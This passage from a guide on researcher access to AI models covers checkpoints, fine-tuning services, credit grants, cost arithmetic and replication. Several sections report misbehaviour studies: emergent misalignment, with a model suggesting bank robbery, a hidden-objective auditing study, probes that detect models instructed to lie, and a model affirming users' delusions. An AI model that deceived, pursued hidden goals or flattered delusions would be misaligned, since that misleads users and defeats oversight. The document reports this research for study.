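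Checkpoints let a researcher see how a behaviour develops during training. Running the audit on each would show whether the gender gap grew gradually or appeared suddenly, and at what stage. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built the Pythia models for such studies. It trained models of many sizes, up to 12 billion weights, on the same public texts in the same order, and published 154 checkpoints of each. Ai2 also releases the data, code and checkpoints for its Olmo models. These studies require storage and time but no training. The 154 checkpoints of the largest Pythia model fill about 3.7 terabytes. A provider's dated snapshots can't replace checkpoints because they are separate finished models, and the provider may have changed the data, the method and much else between two of them.

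A scaling law describes how a model's performance changes with its size, its data or the computation used to train it. Researchers fit one by training a series of models with the same recipe and drawing a curve through the results, which they may extend to larger models. A modest series takes little computation. Suppose four models have 100, 200, 400 and 800 million weights, and each reads 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb. At six operations per weight per token, training all four takes about 10²⁰ operations, or eight days on the processor from the earlier example. The largest model accounts for three-quarters of that, because doubling the size quadruples the computation. Researchers can't fit such a curve properly with closed models, which is why Hackenburg and colleagues trained open-weight ones for their persuasion study.

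Chance also affects training, because a random seed sets a model's starting weights and usually the order of its training texts. Two runs with different seeds can produce models that behave differently. Suppose leaving out the health forums narrows the gender gap by 3 points, but repeated runs of the same recipe vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one run of each recipe, the difference has a standard error of 2.8 points and means very little. Five runs of each take five times the compute, but they reduce the standard error to 1.3 points and make the finding fairly convincing. Sending a question to GPT-5.5 twenty times measures only how much one trained model's replies vary, so it can't show how differently a second model would have turned out.

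Training a model with one billion weights on 300 billion tokens takes 1.8 × 10²¹ operations. That would take 139 days on a single processor at the same speed, or 17 days on a server with eight. At an assumed rent of $2 per processor-hour, one run costs about $6,700, so the ten-run experiment would cost $67,000. Training a model with 7 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens would take the same server more than two years and cost about $310,000. Newer processors are several times faster but cost more to rent. A university group can therefore afford controlled experiments on small models, but it has to argue that the results hold for large ones.

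### A discovery through a provider's fine-tuning service

Fine-tuning lets researchers experiment in a limited way on the training of a large model, and for a time outsiders could fine-tune closed models. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment. OpenAI has never released GPT-4o's weights, so an outside team could only have done this through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

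In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment inside OpenAI. They added eight areas of advice, from health to car maintenance, and generated 6,000 questions in each, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. After fine-tuning models on these answers, they gave each model 44 unrelated prompts and had GPT-4o grade the replies. Models trained on wrong answers in a single area became broadly misaligned, while those trained on correct answers did not. One model, trained only on bad car advice, suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Comparing models trained on right and wrong answers gives good evidence that the content of the training data caused the change, and requires no access to the models' internals.

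Wang and colleagues did need that access to explain the effect. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time and many of which have a recognisable meaning. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 or so that had become most active after fine-tuning and added each one to the original model's activations to see whether the replies turned malicious. Ten had the strongest effect, and one of these, which they call a "toxic persona", controlled the misalignment best. Adding it made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

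The study used GPT-4o to write the training examples and grade the answers, and o3, another OpenAI model, to help describe what the features meant. API credits could cover these uses for an outside researcher. But the study also required recording and altering GPT-4o's activations, which only OpenAI could do.

Outsiders have since done both parts of the work on models whose internals they could access. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 17 to 35 per cent across four models and three sets of harmful training data. In every model, fine-tuning amplified the same broad types of feature, including sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent for models fine-tuned on medicine, finance and sport, each tested with eight replies to each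 of 168 prompts. The two papers used different tests, so their rates aren't comparable.

The second of these experiments also included a measurement that a closed model's API wouldn't allow, because it requires the probability of every token in a text the researcher has chosen, even one the model would hardly ever produce. The researchers took pairs of fixed replies, one misaligned and one aligned, and calculated how far fine-tuning had shifted the model's preference towards the misaligned one. The shift was positive in at least 49 of 50 pairs for each model, and in nine of ten pairs they had held back for checking.

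OpenAI has since been closing the fine-tuning service that made the original discovery possible. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never run one, and in July it shut out those that hadn't recently used a fine-tuned model. From 6 January 2027 the remaining customers can't start new jobs either. GPT-4o and all its fine-tuned versions shut down eight days later. A researcher new to the service who receives OpenAI credits in December 2026 therefore can't repeat the Betley experiment on GPT-4o, the model originally used. Anthropic describes fine-tuning of Claude as a preview through Amazon's Bedrock service, which Anthropic's science credits don't cover.

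### Hosted training and remote access to activations

Researchers can now fine-tune open-weight models in much the same way, without managing hardware. One service for this is Tinker, run by the AI company Thinking Machines. The researcher writes the training program in Python, and Tinker assigns the processors, schedules the work and handles the checkpoints, according to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025). At launch, it supported a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 235 billion weights. The company has since added its own model, Inkling, whose weights anyone can download, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports.

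Tinker also has credit grants. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* announced research grants starting at $5,000, five times OpenAI's maximum, and grants of $250 per student for university courses. Thinking Machines' later *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers up to $50,000 for safety research on open-weight models. It specifically invites work on emergent misalignment, including whether ordinary fine-tuning could cause it by accident.

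For a study like Betley's, a Tinker grant is probably a better choice than OpenAI credits. The researcher still depends on one company's service and prices, but the starting model's weights are public, so another team with the training examples and settings can repeat the work elsewhere. Researchers can't use Tinker to study how the original training shaped a model, because every job starts with a model that has already been trained.

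For studies that need a model's activations, the main option in the United States is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Northeastern University runs with a publicly funded computing centre at the University of Illinois. Researchers write experiments with NNsight, a free software library, and can test them on a small model on a laptop before running the same code on a large model on NDIF's processors. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) describes a way for many users to share one loaded copy of a model. Sharing is far cheaper than giving each group its own server because an experiment may occupy the model for only a fraction of a second.

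NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B among its models, and researchers can request others, including checkpoints. Loading Llama 405B takes at least eleven 80 GB processors, so free access to it is worth far more than a small hardware grant. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service is open to researchers and students with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. The software is available everywhere.

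The European counterpart, eDIF, is smaller. Heithoff and colleagues piloted it from May to June 2025 on eight processors at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. They chose 16 researchers in seven countries from 29 applicants. Activation patching was among the most popular methods. By the last week, the server handled over 700 requests in a day. Participants rated it 4.2 out of 5 for ease of use, although downloads of activations were slow and some runs stopped before finishing. In 2026, Michaelov and colleagues still listed eDIF as available to researchers, but researchers would need to confirm that before planning a project around it.

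Researchers who need only replies or token probabilities can query a hosted open-weight model, but the model may not stay online. Jetstream, an academic cloud in the United States, removed DeepSeek R1 in May 2026 and Llama 4 Scout in October, according to the change log in its *Inference Service Overview*. Researchers who rely on such a service should keep a copy of the weights.

### The case for giving outsiders more access

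Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access. Black-box access means text alone, sometimes including the model's reasoning. Grey-box access adds token probabilities or some activations. White-box access is full access, including gradients and the freedom to fine-tune. A standard API credit grant provides black-box access, or limited grey-box access where the model returns token probabilities.

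The main argument for giving evaluators more than API access is that they might otherwise miss dangers. A model may have a harmful ability that it doesn't show in response to ordinary prompts, and an evaluator who can alter its activations or fine-tune it is more likely to bring it out. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested something similar by giving a model a hidden objective and asking separate teams to find it. A team with the weights and training data succeeded, and the team restricted to an API failed. More access also lets outsiders check a company's safety claims.

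Companies have reasons to refuse deeper access. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and inspect its safety filters learns what harm the model could do and how to get past the filters, and this information would help attackers if it leaked. Deeper access also makes it easier to steal weights or copy trade secrets. Even token probabilities can reveal something about a model's size, because the model calculates its scores from a fixed-length list of numbers, and a researcher who collects enough scores can work out the list's length. Protecting against these risks takes staff time, which companies may not want to spend on outsiders.

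Charnock and colleagues think safeguards can deal with most of these risks. A company could run an outsider's analysis on its own computers and return only the results, much as NDIF does for open-weight models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on the company's premises, under strict confidentiality agreements. But it concedes that the two highest of its four levels of assurance aren't yet feasible.

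These proposals are for evaluators and auditors, a few of whom now work inside the companies, and would do little for an academic with $1,000 of credits. Anthropic says it reserves non-public models for very few testing partnerships because it couldn't sustain such access in a free programme with many users. The security argument is hard to dismiss for a company's newest models. It seems weaker for old models that many open-weight models have overtaken, yet providers don't expose the internals of those either.

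### Trading access for data and compute

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how far more queries can make up for access that companies won't grant. In each of three simulated audits, the researchers trained a small network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied the probe's size, how much of the target model it could access, and how many queries it had.

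One audit estimated the fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, in 1,650 small classifiers whose gaps the team already knew. With a reasonably large probe, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing inside the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs. The result is encouraging for the medical audit, which measures the same kind of gap.

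Another audit tested whether a probe could detect a developer who cheats by answering a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. When the probe saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions, it did no better than chance, however many queries it had. It did better with the model's raw score, better still with the layer nearest the output, and best with the layer nearest the input. Buying more queries would not make up for the missing access, because the predictions don't contain the evidence of cheating.

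The audit closest to current AI research tested lie detection in four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Goyal and colleagues scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random lie above a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no activations, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and the activations of one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that layer. Deeper layers added very little. Data can therefore replace much of the access, though usually not all of it. For Mistral, one of the four models, enough data made up the difference.

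The probes were trained on models instructed to deceive, and they did much worse on other kinds of lies. With full access and all the data, they averaged 0.99 on the kind they were trained on but only 0.67 on others, such as a model falsely denying that it knew something. On one type, two of the probes did no better than guessing. Extra data often made the results worse, perhaps because the probes had learned the peculiarities of their training examples. A lie detector may therefore score well in a paper because of how the researchers produced the lies.

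In this experiment, "compute" refers only to the size of the probe, which has at most 200,000 weights, few enough for any laptop to train. So the finding that compute added little to lie detection doesn't help a funder judge whether a project needs a server. To measure the value of access, Goyal and colleagues also needed full access to every model they tested.

### Do findings on open-weight models apply to closed ones?

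A researcher without access to GPT-5.5's activations can study an open-weight model instead, hoping that the two work alike. Chlenski and colleagues tested whether models work alike, using 11 from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They gave the models 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages and compared log-odds between each pair of models. They then removed sentences one at a time and compared the effects.

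An open-weight model's log-odds typically accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in a closed model's. When a sentence was removed from the passage, the effect on one model typically accounted for only 40 per cent of the variation in the effect on the other, and for 3 per cent in the worst pair. Two models can therefore give the same answer while relying on different parts of the passage, so a correct explanation of Llama's answers could be wrong for GPT-4o even when the two agree.

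Part of the agreement on answers also comes from both models often being right. Chlenski and colleagues found that the log-odds from a small Llama model and GPT-4o shared 66 per cent of their variation overall, but only 42 per cent on questions with true answers and 35 per cent on those with false answers. Removing a sentence changed the activations by similar amounts across the open-weight models, but the directions of those changes relative to the answer were less similar.

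Emergent misalignment is evidence on the other side. Betley's team discovered it in a closed model, and later researchers found it in several open-weight ones. The types of feature that grew stronger also look much like the misaligned personas that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o. The later researchers knew what to look for, so the match is weaker evidence than an independent discovery would have been. Still, it suggests that broad findings, such as which kind of training causes which kind of harm, carry over from closed to open models better than detailed accounts of which part of a prompt or network produced an answer.

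The closed models Chlenski and colleagues tested were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and a small Gemini, all well behind those on sale in late 2026. Nobody can yet run their test on the strongest models, because the newer GPT and Claude families don't return the probabilities it needs. A researcher could estimate those probabilities by asking each question many times. With 400 replies to a question that a model answers "yes" half the time, the estimate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points.

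A mechanistic study could make good use of a credit grant by testing whether an explanation developed on an open-weight model also applies to a closed one. For example, a researcher could work out which details of a patient's description cause a gender gap in the open-weight model's medical advice, predict how removing each detail would change the closed model's advice, and use the credits to test those predictions. Failed predictions would show that the explanation doesn't apply to the closed model, while successful ones would make it more plausible without proving it.

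## Getting a grant and working out what it buys

A researcher who wants to test such predictions on a closed model, or run the medical audit on one, can apply for credits from the company that sells it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have programmes for academics, with very different terms.

| | OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Anthropic AI for Science | Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Google Gemini Academic Program |
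|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Up to $1,000 | Up to $20,000 | Confirm with Anthropic | No figure given |
| Duration | 12 months | 6 months | Confirm with Anthropic | No figure given |
| Who can apply | Researchers at universities, research organisations and nonprofits | Researchers at universities and nonprofits | Safety and alignment researchers | Faculty, staff and PhD students |
| Topics | Responsible deployment, risk, effects on society | Science, especially biology | AI safety and alignment | Any science; priorities include evaluation and robotics |
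| Reviews | March, June, September, December | First Monday of each month | Confirm with Anthropic | Monthly |
| Models | Any public OpenAI model | Standard public Claude models | Public Claude models | Gemini models |
| Unspent credits | Expire, with no extension | Available for six months only | Confirm with Anthropic | Google can withdraw credits at its discretion |

OpenAI won't reinstate expired credits or top up a grant. A researcher who needs more credits, or who has moved to another university, has to submit a new application. A request for a further grant should describe progress so far. Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* promises credits and higher rate limits but doesn't say how much credit, so an applicant should ask for the amount and the end date before designing a study around the credits.

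Anthropic's two programmes have different purposes. AI for Science pays for the use of Claude as a research tool, and Anthropic gave drug discovery and agricultural productivity as examples at its launch. The External Researcher Access Program is for safety and alignment research, which may study Claude itself. Anthropic listed it in its help centre in May 2025, but applicants should check that it is still open, because such programmes sometimes close. OpenAI, for example, reopened applications to its own in February 2025 after revising it.

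The medical audit fits OpenAI's programme well, because fairness is on its list of topics, and Google's too, because Google wants better ways to evaluate safety and factuality. It is a poor fit for Anthropic's AI for Science programme, which covers medicine but whose reviewers ask how much Claude would add to the applicant's science. The audit tests Claude rather than using it to treat patients. Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program seems a better fit. Auditing all three companies' models takes three successful applications, or one or two and some cash to pay for the rest.

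In 2023 Cohere began offering academics similar grants of API credits, and Microsoft began awarding credits on its Azure cloud through calls for proposals. Researchers should check the current terms of both, and whether Azure credits would pay for processor time as well as model queries.

ChatGPT for Academic Researchers gives free accounts instead of API credits. It is open to researchers at selected universities with high research activity, and each researcher can invite up to four colleagues from the same institution. An account could still save the audit some money, because a researcher can have Codex write and debug the program that sends the requests and keep the credits for the requests themselves.

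### The price of the medical audit

A study that sends separate questions to a model costs

calls × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

where the token counts are averages per call. Providers quote prices per million tokens, so the result has to be divided by a million.

The audit makes 60,000 calls. Suppose each description and its question take 600 tokens, which is about 450 English words by the rule of thumb in Anthropic's *Pricing*, and each reply takes 400, most of it brief reasoning before a yes or a no. At illustrative prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the audit costs

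60,000 × (600 × $5 + 400 × $25) / 1,000,000 = $780

If the model reasons at length and the company bills 3,000 output tokens per call, the same audit costs $4,680, even though the researcher may see the same yes or no answer.

Actual prices vary by model. The audit sends 20,000 calls to each of three models, and the next table gives the cost at list prices in early December 2026. The price of GPT-6.2 Astra comes from *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), and the price of Gemini 4 Carbon comes from *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* (Faisal, 2026). The batch columns apply the 50 per cent discount that all three companies offer to customers who submit many requests together and wait for the replies.

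| Model (20,000 calls each) | Price per million tokens, input / output | 400 output tokens | 400, in batches | 3,000 output tokens | 3,000, in batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $416 | $208 | $2,496 | $1,248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $208 | $104 | $1,248 | $624 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 / $20 | $208 | $104 | $1,248 | $624 |
| All three | | $832 | $416 | $4,992 | $2,496 |

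Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, would cost as much as Astra. The audit is much cheaper with GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, at $195 with short replies and $1,170 with long ones, before any batch discount. These models are weaker, so they are suitable only if the research question doesn't depend on testing the best ones.

For all these models, an output token costs five times as much as an input token. With long replies, input makes up only 4 per cent of the bill, so trimming the patient descriptions would save almost nothing. The amount of reasoning affects the bill far more. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, sent one request for a drawing to Astra at several reasoning-effort settings. It cost 11.55 cents at "high" and 88.71 cents at "max", nearly eight times as much. At "max" it also cost more than on the previous Astra (63.21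 cents), even though OpenAI had cut the price per token by 20 per cent. This is only one prompt, but it shows why researchers can't work out what a study will cost from the price list alone. According to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, the API rejects requests that try to switch reasoning off.

OpenAI's $1,000 would therefore pay for the Astra part of the audit with short replies but not with long ones, even in batches. The researcher could send each description 10 times instead of 20. That would halve the cost to $624, which for most purposes would justify the increase in the margin of error on the average gender gap from about 1.6 percentage points to 2.1.

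Caching, the other common discount, would save this study little. When a provider receives text it has recently processed, it can reuse some of the work, and it charges less for that input. On Claude Opus 5.5, storing a prompt for five minutes costs 25 per cent more than the normal input price, and each reuse costs 5 per cent of the normal price. The audit sends every description 20 times, so perfect caching would cut its input bill for Opus by 89 per cent. But most of the bill is for output. Across the three models, the total would fall from $832 to about $660 with short replies, and from $4,992 to about $4,820 with long ones. Adding the batch discount would bring those totals to roughly $330 and $2,410.

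Even that is optimistic, because providers usually set a minimum length for caching, often 1,024 tokens, and the audit's prompts have 600. The random order that protects the audit against a mid-study update can also put more than five minutes between one copy of a prompt and the next. Giving up the random order to save $170 would be a mistake.

Prices can also change between the application and the study. Google doubled the price of Gemini 4 Carbon on 1 December, after three weeks' notice, so the Carbon part of the audit cost half as much in November. Google will double the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 January 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI have recently cut the price of their top models by a fifth. A grant is a fixed number of dollars, so each price change affects how much model usage it buys.

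### Why agents cost so much more

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, such as running code or searching the web, while a program feeds the result of each step back to it. The program must resend the whole history at each step, so the total input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and takes 50 steps. At each step the model writes 500 tokens and the tools return 1,500, so the history grows by 2,000. Over the whole run, the program sends

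50 × 5,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 49) = 2.7 million

input tokens and receives 25,000 output tokens. On Claude Opus 5.5 the input costs $10.80 and the output 50 cents, for a total of $11.30. A single call in the audit, with a short reply, costs about one cent on the same model.

Caching cuts the cost of this run from $11.30 to $1.53, because nearly everything the program sends at each step is a repeat. Storing the 103,000 new tokens once costs 52 cents, reading the other 2.6 million from the cache costs another 52 cents, and the output accounts for the rest. Batches don't help, since the program needs each reply before it can write the next request. Anthropic also offers no batch discount on the agents it hosts.

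At Astra's prices, the same run costs about $3.07 with caching, so OpenAI's $1,000 would pay for around 325 runs, enough for only three attempts at each of 100 tasks.

Measured costs are of the same order. In 2025 Sayash Kapoor and colleagues tested agents for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which publicly compares agents on cost and accuracy. They spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, or $1.84 per attempt. Covering the total would take forty of OpenAI's largest grants or two of Anthropic's.

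Two agents can have very different costs even when the price per token is the same. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks, at 5 per cent of the cost (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost*, 2026). Both models cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so most of the difference must come from how many tokens each one used. OpenAI was comparing its own product with a rival's, and it noted that Fable's results left out nine tasks. But even if the true ratio were five to one instead of twenty to one, a budget based on Astra would cover only about a fifth of the same work with Fable.

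Tools add further charges. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge $10 per 1,000 web searches, plus the normal price for the text a search returns. Anthropic estimates that a research paper PDF can run to 125,000 tokens. Reading one that long costs 50 cents on Opus, and the paper stays in the history for every later step. If a single request to Astra exceeds 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by half for the whole request. A researcher can avoid some of these charges by having the program shorten old tool results, but that changes the agent and possibly its score.

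### From the pilot to the last call

The first step is to buy a little credit and run a pilot. For the audit, 200 calls to each model would be enough, each with a different patient description, since repeating one description would show only how much the replies to it vary. With long replies, this costs about $50 at list prices. If the output averages 3,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 2,000, the standard error of the pilot's average is about 5 per cent, which is accurate enough for a budget.

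Google has a free tier for some of its models, but it uses the content that free users send to improve its products. A researcher who pilots unpublished test questions there risks giving them to a company whose models they are supposed to test. The free tier also excludes both flagship Gemini 4 models.

The pilot also shows whether the intended model is answering. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* warns that safeguards pass many biology queries to less capable models. API customers have to configure this fallback themselves, so an audit that uses Fable should record the model named in each reply. Life scientists can apply to Anthropic's verification programme to get safeguards that interfere less with their work, preferably before the credits start to run out.

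The researcher then estimates the cost by putting the pilot's token counts into the formula and adding calls that the design leaves out. The audit has to query flagged pairs of patients again, and 50 such pairs would add 6,000 calls, a tenth of the original total. Some requests will fail, and at least one prompt will probably contain a mistake. With a margin of 30 per cent, the long-reply version run in batches costs about $3,240: $1,620 for OpenAI and $810 each for Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's maximum grant falls $620 short of its share, so the researcher has to make up the difference with cash, fewer repeats or a cheaper model.

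An application should include this arithmetic. Anthropic judges proposals on scientific merit, likely impact, technical feasibility and the team's credentials, and it screens them for biosecurity risks. A pilot is direct evidence of feasibility. A team applying to Anthropic should submit one application for a single account, which its members can share. OpenAI checks that the project fits its priorities and that the applicant and institution are genuine.

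The waiting time depends heavily on when a researcher applies. A researcher who misses OpenAI's December review must wait until March, and OpenAI expects to deliver credits four to six weeks after a review ends. If the review finishes at the end of March, the credits should arrive between late April and mid-May. Anthropic's next reviews are on 7 December and 4 January. It doesn't write to unsuccessful applicants individually, so a researcher needs to decide in advance how long to wait before finding the money elsewhere. Anthropic suggests buying credits in the meantime. It also states on its price list that academic discounts "may be available", so it is worth emailing to ask.

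How fast a study can run also depends on the provider's rate limits, which cap the requests or tokens an account can send per minute. With long replies, each model in the audit handles 72 million tokens, which would take 12 hours under an illustrative limit of 100,000 tokens a minute. At the same limit, the agent experiment's 500 runs of 2.7 million tokens each would take more than nine days if the provider counts cached tokens towards the limit. To qualify for a higher limit, an OpenAI customer on the free tier has to register a payment card. OpenAI puts a temporary $5 hold on the card but still deducts the cost of the calls from the credits. Researchers should request a higher limit as soon as the grant arrives, or before.

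The last step is to plan backwards from the expiry date. With a six-month grant from Anthropic, the researcher might repeat a small pilot in the first month to check that prices and token counts haven't changed, do the main run in the second, and query the flagged pairs again by the fourth. That leaves two months for fixing problems. Peer review may easily take longer than that, so any request for another experiment will probably come after the credits have expired. A cash reserve of $250 would pay to rerun a tenth of the audit in batches, with long replies.

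### What the same money rents

A funder who could pay for either could spend $1,000 on rented processors instead of credits. At the assumed rent of $2 an hour for an 80 GB processor such as Nvidia's A100, $1,000 buys 500 processor-hours, or about two and a half days on a server with eight processors. A $20,000 grant buys 10,000 processor-hours, or 52 days on the same server. Rents vary between companies and over time, and the hardware costs below scale with them, so at $4 an hour those costs would double.

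The number of questions an open-weight model can answer in that time depends on its size and on how many requests the software handles at once. Suppose one processor generates 2,000 tokens a second in total from a model with 8 billion weights, and four processors together generate 1,500 a second from a model with 70 billion. These speeds are plausible for A100s handling many requests at once, though researchers should measure them on their own set-up. Reading a prompt is quicker than generating an answer, because the model can process all the prompt's tokens together. The table shows how many of the audit's calls each budget would pay for, at 600 input and 400 output tokens per call.

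| Way of running the calls | $1,000 | $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, in batches | 96,000 | 1.9 million |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, in batches | 385,000 | 7.7 million |
| GPT-6 Luna, in batches | 7.7 million | 154 million |
| Open-weight model, 70 billion weights, on rented processors | 1.1 million | 22 million |
| Open-weight model, 8 billion weights, on rented processors | 6.8 million | 136 million |

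Running even the larger open-weight model on rented hardware costs less than a tenth as much as using Astra. But GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest flagship-series model on OpenAI's September price list, costs slightly less per call than an 8-billion-weight model on a rented processor. A single research group usually can't keep its processors busy all day, as a company with millions of customers can.

The hardware figures assume the processors are busy for every hour the researcher pays for. If they are busy a tenth of the time, each call costs ten times as much. At full use, the 70-billion-parameter model would cost $54 for 60,000 calls, compared with $156 for Sol in batches, so renting is cheaper only if the server is working more than about a third of the time. Forgetting to switch off four processors over a weekend costs $384, far more than the $102 saved by renting.

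If setting up the server takes a research assistant one day at $35 an hour, it adds $280 to the cost of renting hardware. On the short-reply audit, renting saves only $102 over Sol before setup, so it costs more overall. With 3,000 output tokens per call, the open-weight model costs $285 and Sol costs $936, so renting is much cheaper even with setup. A group that expects to run a hundred such audits should rent, provided that an open-weight model can answer its question.

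Credits are thus usually cheaper for a study of modest size, for work that comes in bursts, and for anything a very cheap closed model can do. Hardware is cheaper when a researcher has hundreds of millions of tokens to generate, needs something stronger than the cheapest models, and can keep the processors busy. For a researcher with no other funding, $1,000 of free Astra calls may be worth more than hardware with a lower price per token, because they can't afford the rent.

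Experiments inside a model have no price per call to compare. The 640,000 activation swaps described earlier would cost about $48 in rented compute. With $20,000, a group could also pay for about three of the billion-weight training runs.

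## Designing a study that others can repeat

A researcher who pays for the medical audit's 60,000 calls can keep the replies but not the model that produced them. Suppose the first team finds a gender gap of 5 points and a second team finds a gap of 2 points a year later. The difference could come from chance, a bug in either team's program, or a change in the model. The first team can make these explanations much easier to tell apart, but only if it plans for this before making the first call.

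### How results change while a model is on sale

The most avoidable cause of a failed replication is the use of a general model name, which the provider can point at a new version at any time. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) had one model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial beliefs and talk to OpenAI's models for 20 turns. It compared its October 2025 results for gpt-5-chat-latest with an August benchmark. In August, harmful behaviours such as treating a delusion as true were about ten times as common as helpful ones such as pushing back. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed. The comparison uses only 14 opening prompts, and other researchers ran the August tests. But chatgpt-4o-latest scored about the same in both months, so a difference in set-up is a less likely explanation.

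The provider can also change the hidden instructions and infrastructure around the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which altered hidden instructions reached users of Grok on X. It also cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that made Claude's replies worse. Nobody detected the bugs for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

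Providers can also withdraw settings that a study relies on. One afternoon in September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 when they were sent through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models. OpenAI's own API still accepted them. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues noticed the change because their method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) requested a single token. Any study that requested a single token through OpenRouter to get a bare "yes" or "no" would have stopped working within the hour.

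Even when nothing changes, identical requests can get different replies. Most of this variation is deliberate, and a setting called temperature, *T*, controls it. If the model gives token *i* a score of *zᵢ*, the chance of picking that token is

P(*i*) = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

Suppose "yes" scores 2, "no" scores 1, and no other token matters. At a temperature of 1, the model outputs "yes" 73 per cent of the time. At 0.5 this rises to 88 per cent, and at 0.1 the model outputs "yes" almost always.

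A low temperature doesn't remove all the variation. The provider's computers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how they round numbers. The next request may also go to a different processor. When Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks, the returned log-probabilities fluctuated around their averages. If two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can decide which comes first, and the rest of the reply depends on that choice. Michaelov and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't offer fully deterministic output.

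### The prime-number dispute

The best-known evidence that a model's behaviour can change comes from a test on prime numbers. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on a range of tasks. One task was to say whether a number was prime, with an instruction to think step by step. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy on 500 numbers fell from 97.6 per cent in March to 2.4 per cent in June. Scientific American repeated these figures in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, and many people took them as proof that GPT-4 had got worse.

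The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a change in behaviour isn't a loss of ability. They explain that a model acquires its abilities in a long and expensive first stage of training, which the company doesn't repeat. Fine-tuning is cheaper and more frequent, and it affects which of those abilities the model displays. They also noticed that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would get full marks. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so they judged the two versions equally bad at the task.

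Chen and colleagues' revised paper uses 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy falls from 84.0 per cent to 51.1, while GPT-3.5's rises from 49.6 to 76.2. If GPT-4's results on the primes stayed the same, the March version must have got about 70 per cent of the composites right, so it wasn't always answering "prime". The two teams' results are still compatible, because they tested different kinds of composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and more than half of all composites in that range are even, while Narayanan and Kapoor left out any number with a factor below 30. The March version probably recognised the easy composites and guessed on the hard ones.

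The June version also did not follow the instruction to think step by step, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's main point, because a model that skips the working may still be able to do it. Someone who relied on the old prompt, though, was affected much as if the model had lost the ability.

Both snapshots were available under their own dates, so the test shows how much a new version can differ from an old one, but not whether a snapshot changes after release.

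### Detecting silent changes

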